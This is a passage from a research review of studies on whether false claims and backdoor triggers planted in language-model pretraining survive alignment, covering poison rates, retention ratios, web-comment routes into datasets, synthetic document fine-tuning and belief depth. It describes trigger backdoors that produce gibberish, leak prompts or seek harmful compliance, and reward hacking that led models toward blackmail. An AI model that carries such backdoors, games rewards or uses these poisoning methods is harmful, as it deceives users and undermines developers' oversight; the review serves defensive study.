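In another experiment, He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B on insecure code, after which 29.5% of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions were harmful. SFT on general safety examples reduced this to 3.8%, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it to 3.2% after a short round of SFT. When they trained both models on insecure code again, using 18,000 examples, the rate rose to 14.8% in the SFT model but only 6.3% in the GRPO model. Reinforcement learning can therefore suppress a behavior more durably than SFT, provided the model produces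 some good answers to reward.

These tests don't show what happens to false beliefs from pretraining. The researchers had added the bad habits by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that facts learned that way are easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. He and colleagues also chose training data to counter the bad behavior. If nobody targets a false belief, rewarding the model for solving math problems provides no training signal to change that belief.

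### Why some base models are more fragile

The damage also depends on the base model. Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that, beyond a certain point, more pretraining keeps improving the base model but makes the post-trained model worse, an effect known as catastrophic overtraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding.

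Watts and colleagues explain the fragility with an approximation for small changes to the weights:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · distance² · curvature

The distance is how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and the curvature, or sharpness, is how steeply the loss rises in that direction. With a distance of 0.1 and a curvature of 20, the loss rises by 0.1. Doubling the curvature doubles this increase, and doubling the distance quadruples it. A large change in a flat direction may therefore do less damage than a small one in a steep direction, which helps explain why Harmon and colleagues found the size of the weight change a poor guide to forgetting.

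The researchers pretrained models with 60 million parameters on 12 to 192 billion tokens. With more pretraining, both the curvature in the direction of later fine-tuning and the damage from fine-tuning on code increased. The longest run used about 3,200 tokens per parameter, compared with about 850 for Olmo 3 7B, so the problem may be unusually severe in these small models.

Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to produce a flatter base model. At each step, SAM shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This favors weights that still work well after small changes. In the 60-million-parameter model with the most pretraining, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1 in the version trained with SAM and 0.5 in the version trained without it, when both had learned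 the code equally well.

SAM roughly doubles the computation in each step, so for a larger test the researchers used it only at the end of pretraining. They trained OLMo 2 1B, already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard method. The SAM version scored slightly lower before post-training (42.9 against 43.2 on an average of benchmarks). But after SFT on MetaMath, a set of math problems, its benchmark performance fell 31% less than the standard version's. The drop was 22% smaller with another math dataset and 35% smaller with Tülu 3, a general instruction dataset, but SAM didn't reduce forgetting after training on texts about music.

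Two simpler changes also made the small models less fragile: raising the peak learning rate in pretraining and shortening the final phase in which the learning rate falls. Both could make the base model slightly worse, so a developer who chooses the base model with the lowest pretraining loss may choose one that loses more of what it learned during SFT. Watts and colleagues didn't test whether flatter base models also lose less under reinforcement learning.

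## Persistence: false content planted in pretraining and tested after alignment

The bad habits that He and colleagues tried to remove had come from fine-tuning. To test whether alignment removes false content learned in pretraining, researchers write text that makes a false claim, mix it into the pretraining data at a known rate and train a model on the mixture. They then post-train the model on data without the claim and measure whether its answers still favor the claim. Most of this work comes from security researchers, who call planting such text "data poisoning" because an attacker could do the same by putting text on the web.

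### Four models and one ratio

A model may favor a claim without ever having read the planted text, and post-training may change how strongly it does so. The experiment therefore needs four models: a poisoned and a clean base model, and the two models that the same post-training produces from them. If the score is how often a model favors the planted claim, then

effect before = score of poisoned base model − score of clean base model

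effect after = score of poisoned post-trained model − score of clean post-trained model

retention ratio = effect after / effect before

In one experiment with 65-million-parameter models, the planted text promoted one brand over a rival. The poisoned base model favored that brand 73.9% of the time and the clean one 55.3%, a difference of 18.6 points. After SFT, the figures were 63.9% and 56.5%, a difference of 7.4 points, so the retention ratio was 40%. Assuming a 50% baseline instead of measuring clean models would have given a ratio of 13.9/23.9, or 58%.

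A ratio near 1 means post-training hardly weakened the effect. A ratio near 0 means the effect has disappeared from the answers, which could be loss of access, suppression or erasure. The ratio is unreliable when the effect in the base model is small, because a point or two of noise changes it greatly.

Ideally, the clean model would be trained on the same amount of text about the same subjects, but with true or neutral statements. Without this matched control, part of the effect might come from the names appearing more often in the poisoned model's training data. The studies below used ordinary unpoisoned models. The lack of a matched control matters less when the planted text mentions both brands and the test compares two sentences that differ only in which name comes first.

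### Planted beliefs after SFT and DPO

For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, they planted 0.1% of the tokens, or about 100 million. They then trained the models with SFT and DPO on conversations meant to make them helpful and safe.

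They wrote the planted text as chats between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing chatbots. None of these matched the format they later used in post-training, because a real attacker wouldn't know that format.

For one attack, the researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. They picked the favored product in each pair at random, for example Fitbit over Garmin. For the factual comparisons they always favored the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair or comparison, with two opposite answers to each question. The researchers put 40 of each 50 questions into the pretraining text with the favored answer and kept the other 10 for testing, which gave 500 test questions on products and 500 on facts.

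The test compares the probabilities a model gives to the two answers. If a user asks about printers, for example, the attack succeeds when the model gives a higher probability to "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

After SFT alone and after SFT with DPO, the poisoned models favored the planted answers more often than the clean models did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues plot the increases on a scale that runs to 25 percentage points. A poisoned model can show such an increase and still favor the truth at least half the time. For example, if a clean model favored the false answer on 30% of the factual questions and a poisoned one on 50%, the attack would have added 20 points, but the poisoned model would still favor the truth on the other half.

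Some models did state the falsehoods outright. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, an aligned model with 7 billion parameters answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave invented areas for both. Texas is in fact about 1.6 times as large. But comparing two ready-made answers resembles a test of recognition, and Davidson and colleagues found that recognition outlasts recall. The comparison may therefore detect planted beliefs that a user would seldom see, and it can't show whether a belief affects later decisions.

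Zhang and colleagues showed sample answers from attacked base models but didn't report scores for those models, so we can't calculate a retention ratio from their results. They planned to release 105 copies of their models, covering every size and attack after pretraining, after SFT and after DPO. Anyone with those copies could score the base models on the same 1,000 questions.

### Behavior that depends on a trigger

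The other attacks each planted a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string, called the trigger. In one, the planted chats showed an assistant replying to the trigger with random characters. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models answered up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger with gibberish. Without the trigger, their answers were about as fluent as those of clean models, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

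The gibberish trigger still worked when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were planted, or about 1 million of 100 billion. The researchers didn't repeat the belief test at lower rates.

A different trigger made models repeat the user's prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. This behavior also survived, and larger models leaked more.

The remaining trigger was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. Safety training directly targets this behavior, and afterward the poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues at first concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor. In the version they published in 2025, they instead explain that the models couldn't reliably give coherent harmful answers even before safety training. When they asked a poisoned base model for a smuggling plan, its answer was rambling. The trigger also still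 affected the aligned models, often making them produce incoherent text. The result is weak evidence that safety training removes planted behavior.

### Retention from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested both base and post-trained models, so their results give retention ratios. They took three of Zhang and colleagues' product pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers, put 40 in the pretraining text and used the other 20 in the test.

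The models came in five sizes, each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter (2.6 billion tokens for the smallest and 52 billion for the largest). Each product pair and each poison rate had separate models. Post-training consisted of SFT on the chat and safety portions of Olmo 3's data, with no preference training or reinforcement learning.

The table shows the effects at a 0.1% poison rate, in percentage points averaged over the three product pairs, followed by the retention ratios at all three rates.

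| Parameters | Effect in base model (0.1%) | Effect after SFT (0.1%) | Retention at 0.1% | Retention at 0.01% | Retention at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 33% | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 19% | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 15% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 18% | 21% |

At the 0.1% rate, base models of every size learned the planted preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost much more of it during SFT. In the two largest models, no more than about a fifth of the preference remained after SFT at any of the rates tested.

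Repeating the planted texts more often did not protect the preference from SFT. If a question and answer take up about 50 tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on each of the 40 planted texts about 260 times at the lowest rate and 26,000 times at the highest. The effect in the base model rose from 11.2 points at the lowest rate to 19.0 at the highest, but after SFT it was almost the same at both rates, at 2.3 and 2.6 points.

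Even the most heavily poisoned base models favored the promoted brand in only 72–74% of cases. Because their training repeated the same 40 texts so often, they probably learned part of this preference as specific sentences rather than as a general tendency.

### How much of the remaining effect is noise

The effects after SFT are small, and Graf and colleagues' tables have no error bars. Each score covers 60 test questions, 20 for each product pair. If each answer simply counted as a yes or no, a score near 50% would have a standard error of

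√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

This probably overstates the noise. The published scores aren't multiples of 1/60, so they seem to average the strength of each preference instead of counting answers. The clean and poisoned models also answered the same questions, so any effect a question's wording has on both cancels out when their scores are compared.

The spread among the five clean models gives a better idea of the noise. After SFT, they scored between 51.3% and 56.5%. The poisoned models with 1.3 billion parameters scored 53.6%, 54.6% and 54.0% at the three rates, well within that range. All three effects were positive, but this is less convincing because they were all calculated against the same clean model, which had the lowest score of the five. If that score was 2 points too low by chance, each effect is 2 points too high.

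At the 0.1% poisoning rate, retention rises from 4% in the 709-million-parameter model to 14% in the largest, but this is very weak evidence of a real increase. An error of 2 points in the effect after SFT would put retention anywhere from below zero to 14% in the 709-million-parameter model and from 3% to 24% in the largest. The decline from the smallest models to the largest is more reliable, since the poisoned 65-million-parameter models scored 63.9% after SFT at this rate, far above any clean model.

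Three product pairs are also a narrow basis for a conclusion about beliefs in general. Pretraining data contains a lot of ordinary text about Boeing and Airbus, and a planted preference between less familiar companies might be either more likely or less likely to survive alignment. Zhang and colleagues' 100 comparisons are a broader sample.

### Planted text without dialogue labels

Text that marks its speakers as "User" and "Assistant" looks like the conversations in post-training, but it is also easy to filter out. Graf and colleagues therefore tried two other formats, one with only "Q" and "A" as labels and one with no labels at all. At a poison rate of 0.1%, all three had similar effects on base models, between 17.4 and 20.7 points. The effects after SFT differed more:

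| Parameters | User and assistant labels | Q and A labels | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 7.4 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 150 million | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 260 million | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.3 |

The effect of the unlabeled text disappeared in the largest model. But in the two smallest models it was the strongest of the three, so labels don't always help a planted belief survive. The 2.9-point gap at 1.3 billion parameters is also close to the size of the noise.

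The test format further complicates the comparison. The researchers tested each base model in the format of its planted text but tested every SFT model in its chat format. For a model that had read unlabeled text, both the weights and the question format therefore changed between the two tests. Some of the lost preference might reappear if they questioned the SFT model without chat formatting. Harmon and colleagues recovered many apparently forgotten answers by changing only the prompt. Testing each model in both formats would separate the effect of training from the effect of format.

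### From a web comment to the training data

The rates in these experiments are only realistic if an attacker can get that much text into a pretraining dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances for comments posted on web pages. They detected comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most web data for open models. In a simulation, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality. The probability that a planted comment reaches the training data from a randomly chosen page is therefore

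0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the dataset they examined. But the poison rates above are shares of tokens, not documents. If a typical page has 1,000 tokens and the comment has 50, planted text would make up about 0.007% of all tokens. The poison rate from a very large commenting campaign would then be closer to the experiments' middle rate than to 0.1%.

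Some developers also have another model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from planted gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about brands. Planted claims may therefore reach the model more easily than gibberish triggers, even if the triggers survive post-training better.

### A trigger that simulated alignment removed

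Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger that makes the model output gibberish, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured how easily a model learns the trigger, but they didn't align these models, so they couldn't test whether the trigger would survive alignment.

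They studied alignment with a different backdoor, in which three Latin words made a model switch from English to German. To plant it, they resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on text that contained the trigger followed by German. As a stand-in for safety training, they then fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers. After 250 updates on 2,000 such examples, the trigger almost never worked, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction tuning.

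The researchers also planted the trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo, this time by fine-tuning. In that model, 100 of the German questions with English answers were enough to reduce the trigger's success rate to below 30%, though not to zero.

This training opposed the planted behavior much more directly than most post-training would. The trigger's only effect was to make the model write German, and the model learned to answer in English even when the question gave it a good reason to use German. Nothing in the post-training of Graf and colleagues' models is known to have contradicted the planted claims so directly. Souly and colleagues state that they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

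The German behavior may also have remained in the weights. The researchers did the instruction tuning with LoRA, which freezes the model's existing weights and trains a small set of added ones. If they used LoRA for the simulated alignment too, the poisoned weights stayed frozen through both stages. Removing the added weights would then restore the backdoor completely, which would mean that training had suppressed it rather than erased it.

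### Medical misinformation

False medical claims are closer to what people actually publish. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write fake medical articles, at a cost of less than $100 for 50,000. They mixed the articles into The Pile, a public pretraining dataset, and trained models with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters on it. Reviewers then judged whether the models' continuations of phrases about treatments, risks and side effects were harmful.

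For the 4-billion-parameter models, 0.001% was the lowest poison rate that significantly increased harmful output. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the increase was 4.8% and came from about 2,000 articles with false claims about vaccines.

These were mostly tests of base models. In one additional test, the researchers fine-tuned a poisoned 4-billion-parameter model for ten passes over 16,407 medical question-and-answer pairs and found no significant reduction in harmful output. They used no instruction-tuned models, RLHF or DPO, and warn that results might differ for models trained to follow instructions.

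The fine-tuning test doesn't give a retention ratio either, because it compared the poisoned model before and after SFT without including a clean model that had received the same SFT. A reduction could also have been too small to detect. With 200 answers from each model, for example, a fall in harmful answers from 30% to 25% would not be statistically significant. The result is still evidence that a moderate amount of SFT on correct medical answers doesn't reliably remove planted misinformation.

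### Why the results differ

Of the possible explanations, model size has the most direct evidence, at least for planted preferences in small models. Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the dataset, and Graf and colleagues' base models show a similar pattern. Their 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens at a rate of 0.01%, and their 709-million-parameter model on about 284,000 at 0.001%. The effects on the two base models were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points, but after SFT the smaller model kept 5.5 points and the larger one only 1.5. Weaker initial learning therefore doesn't explain why the larger model lost more of the preference.

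The larger model had read about 11 times as much clean text as the smaller one. Both went through the same SFT recipe at the same learning rate, which may have been relatively high for the larger model. Graf and colleagues didn't vary these factors separately, so the larger model's result might be due to its greater capacity, its longer pretraining or the SFT settings.

The decline may not continue in larger models. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and the survival of planted beliefs in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But they trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which is about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest. Training the larger models for longer might have changed the result. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which larger models kept their backdoors better, though those backdoors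 were planted during fine-tuning.

The amount of post-training could also matter, and there is some evidence of this for triggers. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor at the start of a fine-tuning run, training on about 100,000 harmless examples afterward reduced its success rate almost to zero. In Pythia, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger. Neither result involves a false belief, and none of these studies compared different amounts of ordinary post-training on models with the same planted beliefs, or tested reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

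Post-training probably removes a planted claim more effectively when it covers the same topic. Souly and colleagues' simulated alignment, which targeted the planted behavior directly, worked quickly, whereas the beliefs in Zhang and colleagues' models persisted through general helpfulness and safety training. But the medical model's harmful output did not fall significantly after training on thousands of correct answers about medicine, perhaps because few of them addressed the false claims. Researchers could test this explanation by training some copies of a poisoned model on the planted topic and others on different topics, with the same amount of training for each.

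A trigger may also last longer than a general belief because it never appears in clean post-training data. Brand names can appear there, and even answers that don't contradict the planted claim may change what the model associates with a brand. Zhang and colleagues planted both kinds of content at the same rate, and the trigger had a much larger effect after alignment. However, they measured the trigger's effect by counting gibberish answers and the effect on beliefs by comparing probabilities. They also had no scores from before alignment for either, so the trigger's effect may have been larger to begin with.

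The post-training data alone can't explain the difference, since another kind of planted material can also last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining text about how AI systems behave had effects that persisted through post-training.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues tested whether the planted beliefs that disappeared from a model's answers were still in its weights. The model might hold the planted claim alongside the true one, as Davidson and colleagues' models did, or the planted claim might have replaced the true one. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that falsehoods in continued pretraining can overwrite a model's internal representations of facts.

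Zhang and colleagues' product comparisons would suit the relearning test that Deeb and Roger used. Researchers could retrain an aligned model on the planted preferences for 25 product pairs and test it on the other 25. Because Zhang and colleagues chose the favored products at random, the model couldn't infer the other 25 preferences. If the poisoned model showed those preferences but a clean model given the same retraining did not, alignment had hidden them without erasing them. The factual comparisons would be less suitable, because training on 25 false answers might teach a model to choose wrong answers in general.

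## Depth of belief: from a direct answer to the decisions built on it

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of two ready-made answers can't show whether a model believes a planted claim or has only learned the planted sentences. A model that believed the claim would also use it in tasks that don't mention it, and keep asserting it when a user objects.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measure what they call belief depth. "Belief" here is shorthand for how a model behaves and what its hidden states contain. One of the false claims they implanted was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They looked for:

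- **Generality:** the model uses the claim in related tasks. It might have to write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.
- **Robustness:** the claim survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.
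- **Internal likeness to real knowledge:** a linear probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classifies the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Slocum and colleagues tried three ways of implanting 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One was a system prompt (instructions the model reads before the conversation), for which they chose the most effective of 20 candidates. Another was AlphaEdit, which edits selected weights to link a subject to a new answer. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), imitates pretraining:

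1. The researchers describe a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model proposes kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises them.
3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
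4. They train the model to predict the text, but not the tag. They used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens per claim.

With the system prompt, the model used most claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. With SDF, the model used the claims and usually defended them, even after reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens.

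SDF worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. False reports of recent events were easier to implant, and so were subtler errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.

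When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but used fewer distinct prompts to generate them, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that required it to apply the claim. Testing with direct questions alone would have missed most of the effect of document variety.

The internal evidence is harder to interpret because the ordinary probe classified most claims as true under both SDF and the system prompt, even though the prompted model gave up its claims easily. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may measure how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

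Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to tell the false claims from the true ones. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including ones they had not been trained on. They failed on all the events from after the model's training data ended and on three of the five events from shortly before then. Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

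### A belief that didn't guide later learning

A claim can pass these tests without affecting what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used SDF to teach Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that reward hacking (earning a reward through a loophole without doing the task) is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model endorsed this view in direct answers, in related tasks, and when challenged.

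The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat on coding problems. Models that learn to cheat can start to misbehave more widely, for example by attempting blackmail. Telling a model with a prompt during training that cheating is acceptable largely prevented this, so a model that believed the documents should have been protected too. Instead, the SDF models scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents.

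In another experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did steer later learning as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can add a new association more predictably than override an old one.

### Guess the Capital

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without triggers*, tested whether a direct answer predicts the decisions that depend on it. They trained two copies of a model on statements about the capitals of 43 countries. For each of 11 target countries, one copy, the matched control, received 1,000 extra statements of the true capital. The other received 1,000 false statements in the same positions in the training data, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For the smallest models, both copies also trained on 465 true statements about each target country.

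The direct test gives the model the start of a sentence about a country's capital and compares the average log probability per token of the true and false cities. The model fails if the false city scores higher.

In the game, a fixed rule has to choose the capital from eight city cards, using only the model's answers to seven questions. Each question asks whether the capital is one of four named cities. The training text contains nothing about the game. For a group of cities S, let

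ℓ(S) = ln P("true") − ln P("false")

when the question names the cities in S. The game also asks about the four remaining cities and computes

p = σ( ½ · [ℓ(S) − ℓ(the other four)] )

where σ turns a number into a probability. If ℓ is 3 for the group with Paris and 1 for the other group, p is σ(1), or 73%, and the answer counts as yes. Subtracting the second value cancels any general preference for the word "true".

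Each card has a code of seven yes-or-no answers, and the rule picks the card whose code best matches the model's answers. Any two codes differ on four questions. If only one of the model's answers to the four questions that separate Paris from Berlin fits Berlin, the rule still picks Paris. The rule can rank Berlin above Paris if three of the four answers fit Berlin, or if two do and the tie-break favors Berlin.

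Tian and Rizoiu tested eight models with five training runs each:

| Model | False capital favored in direct test | False card chosen, control | False card chosen, false training | Game accuracy, control | Game accuracy, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
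| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B Base | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B Instruct | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

After training on false capitals, the models favored the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct tests, but false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

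Error correction doesn't explain the whole gap. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the falsely trained Qwen2.5 0.5B sided with the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for truthfully trained models. The 42.4% is still far below the model's 100% in the direct test. The direct test closely resembles the training sentences, but the game requires the model to use the fact in a different kind of question.

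A false fact may have more influence once the model has written it down. Tian and Rizoiu asked Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had been trained on false facts, for the currency used in Chile's capital, and it correctly answered the Chilean peso. When they told it to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin", the false capital from its training, and then "Euro". Across 231 such questions about currencies and continents, answers matched the false city 63 times when the model named the capital first and 1 time when it answered directly. The true answers may not have depended on the capital, since a model can recall Chile's currency directly.

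### Mistakes that don't look like the planted claim

Counting only the times a model chooses the planted false capital can greatly understate the damage. In Gemma 2 9B, false training lowered game accuracy from 88.1% to 61.7%, a loss of 26.4 points. Choices of the planted capital accounted for 10.3 of those points, and choices of other wrong cities accounted for the remaining 16.1.

The scoring rule can produce such errors from a mixture of beliefs. Suppose the model gives Berlin's answer to two of the four questions on which Berlin and Paris differ, Paris's answer to the other two, and a wrong answer to one of the remaining three. Its answers then differ from both cities' codes in three places, but they may differ from Rome's in only one. In that case the rule selects Rome, although Rome never appeared as the capital of France in the training text.

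Some of Gemma's loss was probably more general. Questions that put the true and false capitals in the same group have the same answer whichever capital the model believes is right, but Gemma's accuracy on them fell from 89.3% to 70.2% in a separate run with 128 false statements per country. Qwen2.5 0.5B's accuracy on such questions rose slightly, and its losses were mostly on questions that separated the two capitals.

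### Correct answers with distorted decisions

A model can also pass the direct test on a fact and still make worse decisions that depend on it. With 500 extra false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital when asked directly in 15 of 33 cases (a case is one country in one training run). These cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5-billion-parameter model switched from a correct choice to the false capital, and for 12 of the 18 on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model did.

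The direct test records only which answer scored higher, so it doesn't show how weak the preference had become in both passing and failing cases. In the smaller model's passing cases, the false capital's score had risen from 18.4 nats per token below the true one to 0.15 below. On the test's own scale, that is a preference of about 54 to 46 for the truth, down from near certainty. In the failing cases, the false capital finished 0.30 nats ahead, an almost equally weak preference.

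### Correcting the facts

Tian and Rizoiu next tried to correct a model trained on false statements. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on text in which false statements replaced all the true ones about the target countries, then gave it 2,048 updates on text that stated the true capitals. Afterwards it preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but its game accuracy was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model first trained on true statements scored 88.4% after the same correction.

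Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the fact but not the decisions built on it. But the falsely trained models had scored 81–94% in the game before the correction, so correction seems to have damaged an ability the models still had.

A lingering belief in the false capitals can't explain the damage either, since the corrected models chose them on only 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was right. To check that extra training alone hadn't caused this, the researchers compared correction with equally long training on text that left out the target countries:

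Δ = (corrected − uncorrected, after false training) − (corrected − uncorrected, after true training)

Each term is game accuracy. The three runs gave −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points, so correction did much more harm to models with a history of false training. Tian and Rizoiu tried the same design with other models and kinds of facts, but only this combination had controls that remained good at the game.

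When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, correction did much less damage. Game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, with no consistent difference from truthfully trained models. Pretraining text would normally contain the truth as well as the planted falsehood, so this version is the better guide to what correction would do there. Without correction, the false answers became more common. After 2,048 updates on text that left out the target countries, the number of prompts that produced a false capital had risen from 121 to 146 of 165.

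### Arson and the Australian bushfires

Real misinformation usually contains more than one replaceable fact. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the bushfires. Police had reported legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

Tian and Rizoiu trained separate copies of a Qwen model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. The model was Qwen3.5 according to the paper's main text, but Qwen2.5 1.5B according to its appendix. The posts supplied 100 passages, or 1.8% of the training tokens. Tian and Rizoiu then gave each model 12 prompts about the fires, ten of which didn't mention arson. They repeated the experiment with three seeds, which set the random choices in training.

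Models trained on the misleading posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after corrected training. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the planted number, 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

To separate the number from the story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied each independently. Each row of the table covers 12 answers.

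| Count in the training text | Legal wording in the training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | charges | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | arrests for arson | 58% | 0% |
| 183 | charges | 0% | 42% |
| 183 | arrests for arson | 67% | 42% |

The models learned the false story from the word "arrests" even when the count was correct. The samples are small, but the wording had this effect with every seed.

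Decisions based on the number stayed wrong after the models had mostly stopped giving the false figure of 183. When asked how many people had been charged, models trained on the Facebook posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training and in only 3 of 48 by the end. Many of the later replies were 133. The researchers compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true figure of 24. Wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96.

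Much of that error did not come from the posts, since neutral training also led to 68 wrong decisions and corrected training to 48. No model gave the right number at the end, so this test is better for comparing the three kinds of training than for judging how well any model knew the facts.

### Planting a claim before post-training

These experiments mostly trained an existing model further on false text, and several of the models were already instruction-tuned. They don't show whether the effects on decisions would survive alignment, although some planted preferences do in direct comparisons. In one follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu mixed SFT into the false training, whereas post-training would come afterward. They compared the resulting model's general benchmark scores with those of a model that had SFT alone, and had no control that combined SFT with truthful text.

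SDF on a finished assistant can have side effects that training on the same text before post-training would avoid. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 14B Base on documents about an AI system that promotes animal welfare, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. They trained a matched control on the same amount of ordinary web text instead. They also applied SDF to the control after its post-training.

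| Measure | Control | Documents before post-training | Documents after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of the planted behavior (0–100) | 29 | 46 | 66 |
| Grade-school math problems solved | 82% | 92% | 3% |

Both models trained on the documents gave a probability of about 95% that the documents' invented companies and people were real, compared with 53% for the control. That belief evidently persisted through 200,000 post-training examples, but the researchers report no score from before post-training, so we can't calculate how much of it was retained.

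The model trained on the documents last also gave a higher probability that invented things the documents never mentioned were real, roughly 30 points above the control's, compared with 5 points above when the documents came first. Nutter and colleagues call this effect "reality drift". An experiment that plants a claim in a finished assistant may therefore overstate how strongly the claim would affect behavior if it came from pretraining, and researchers may mistake general confusion for belief.

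### What a sound persistence test needs

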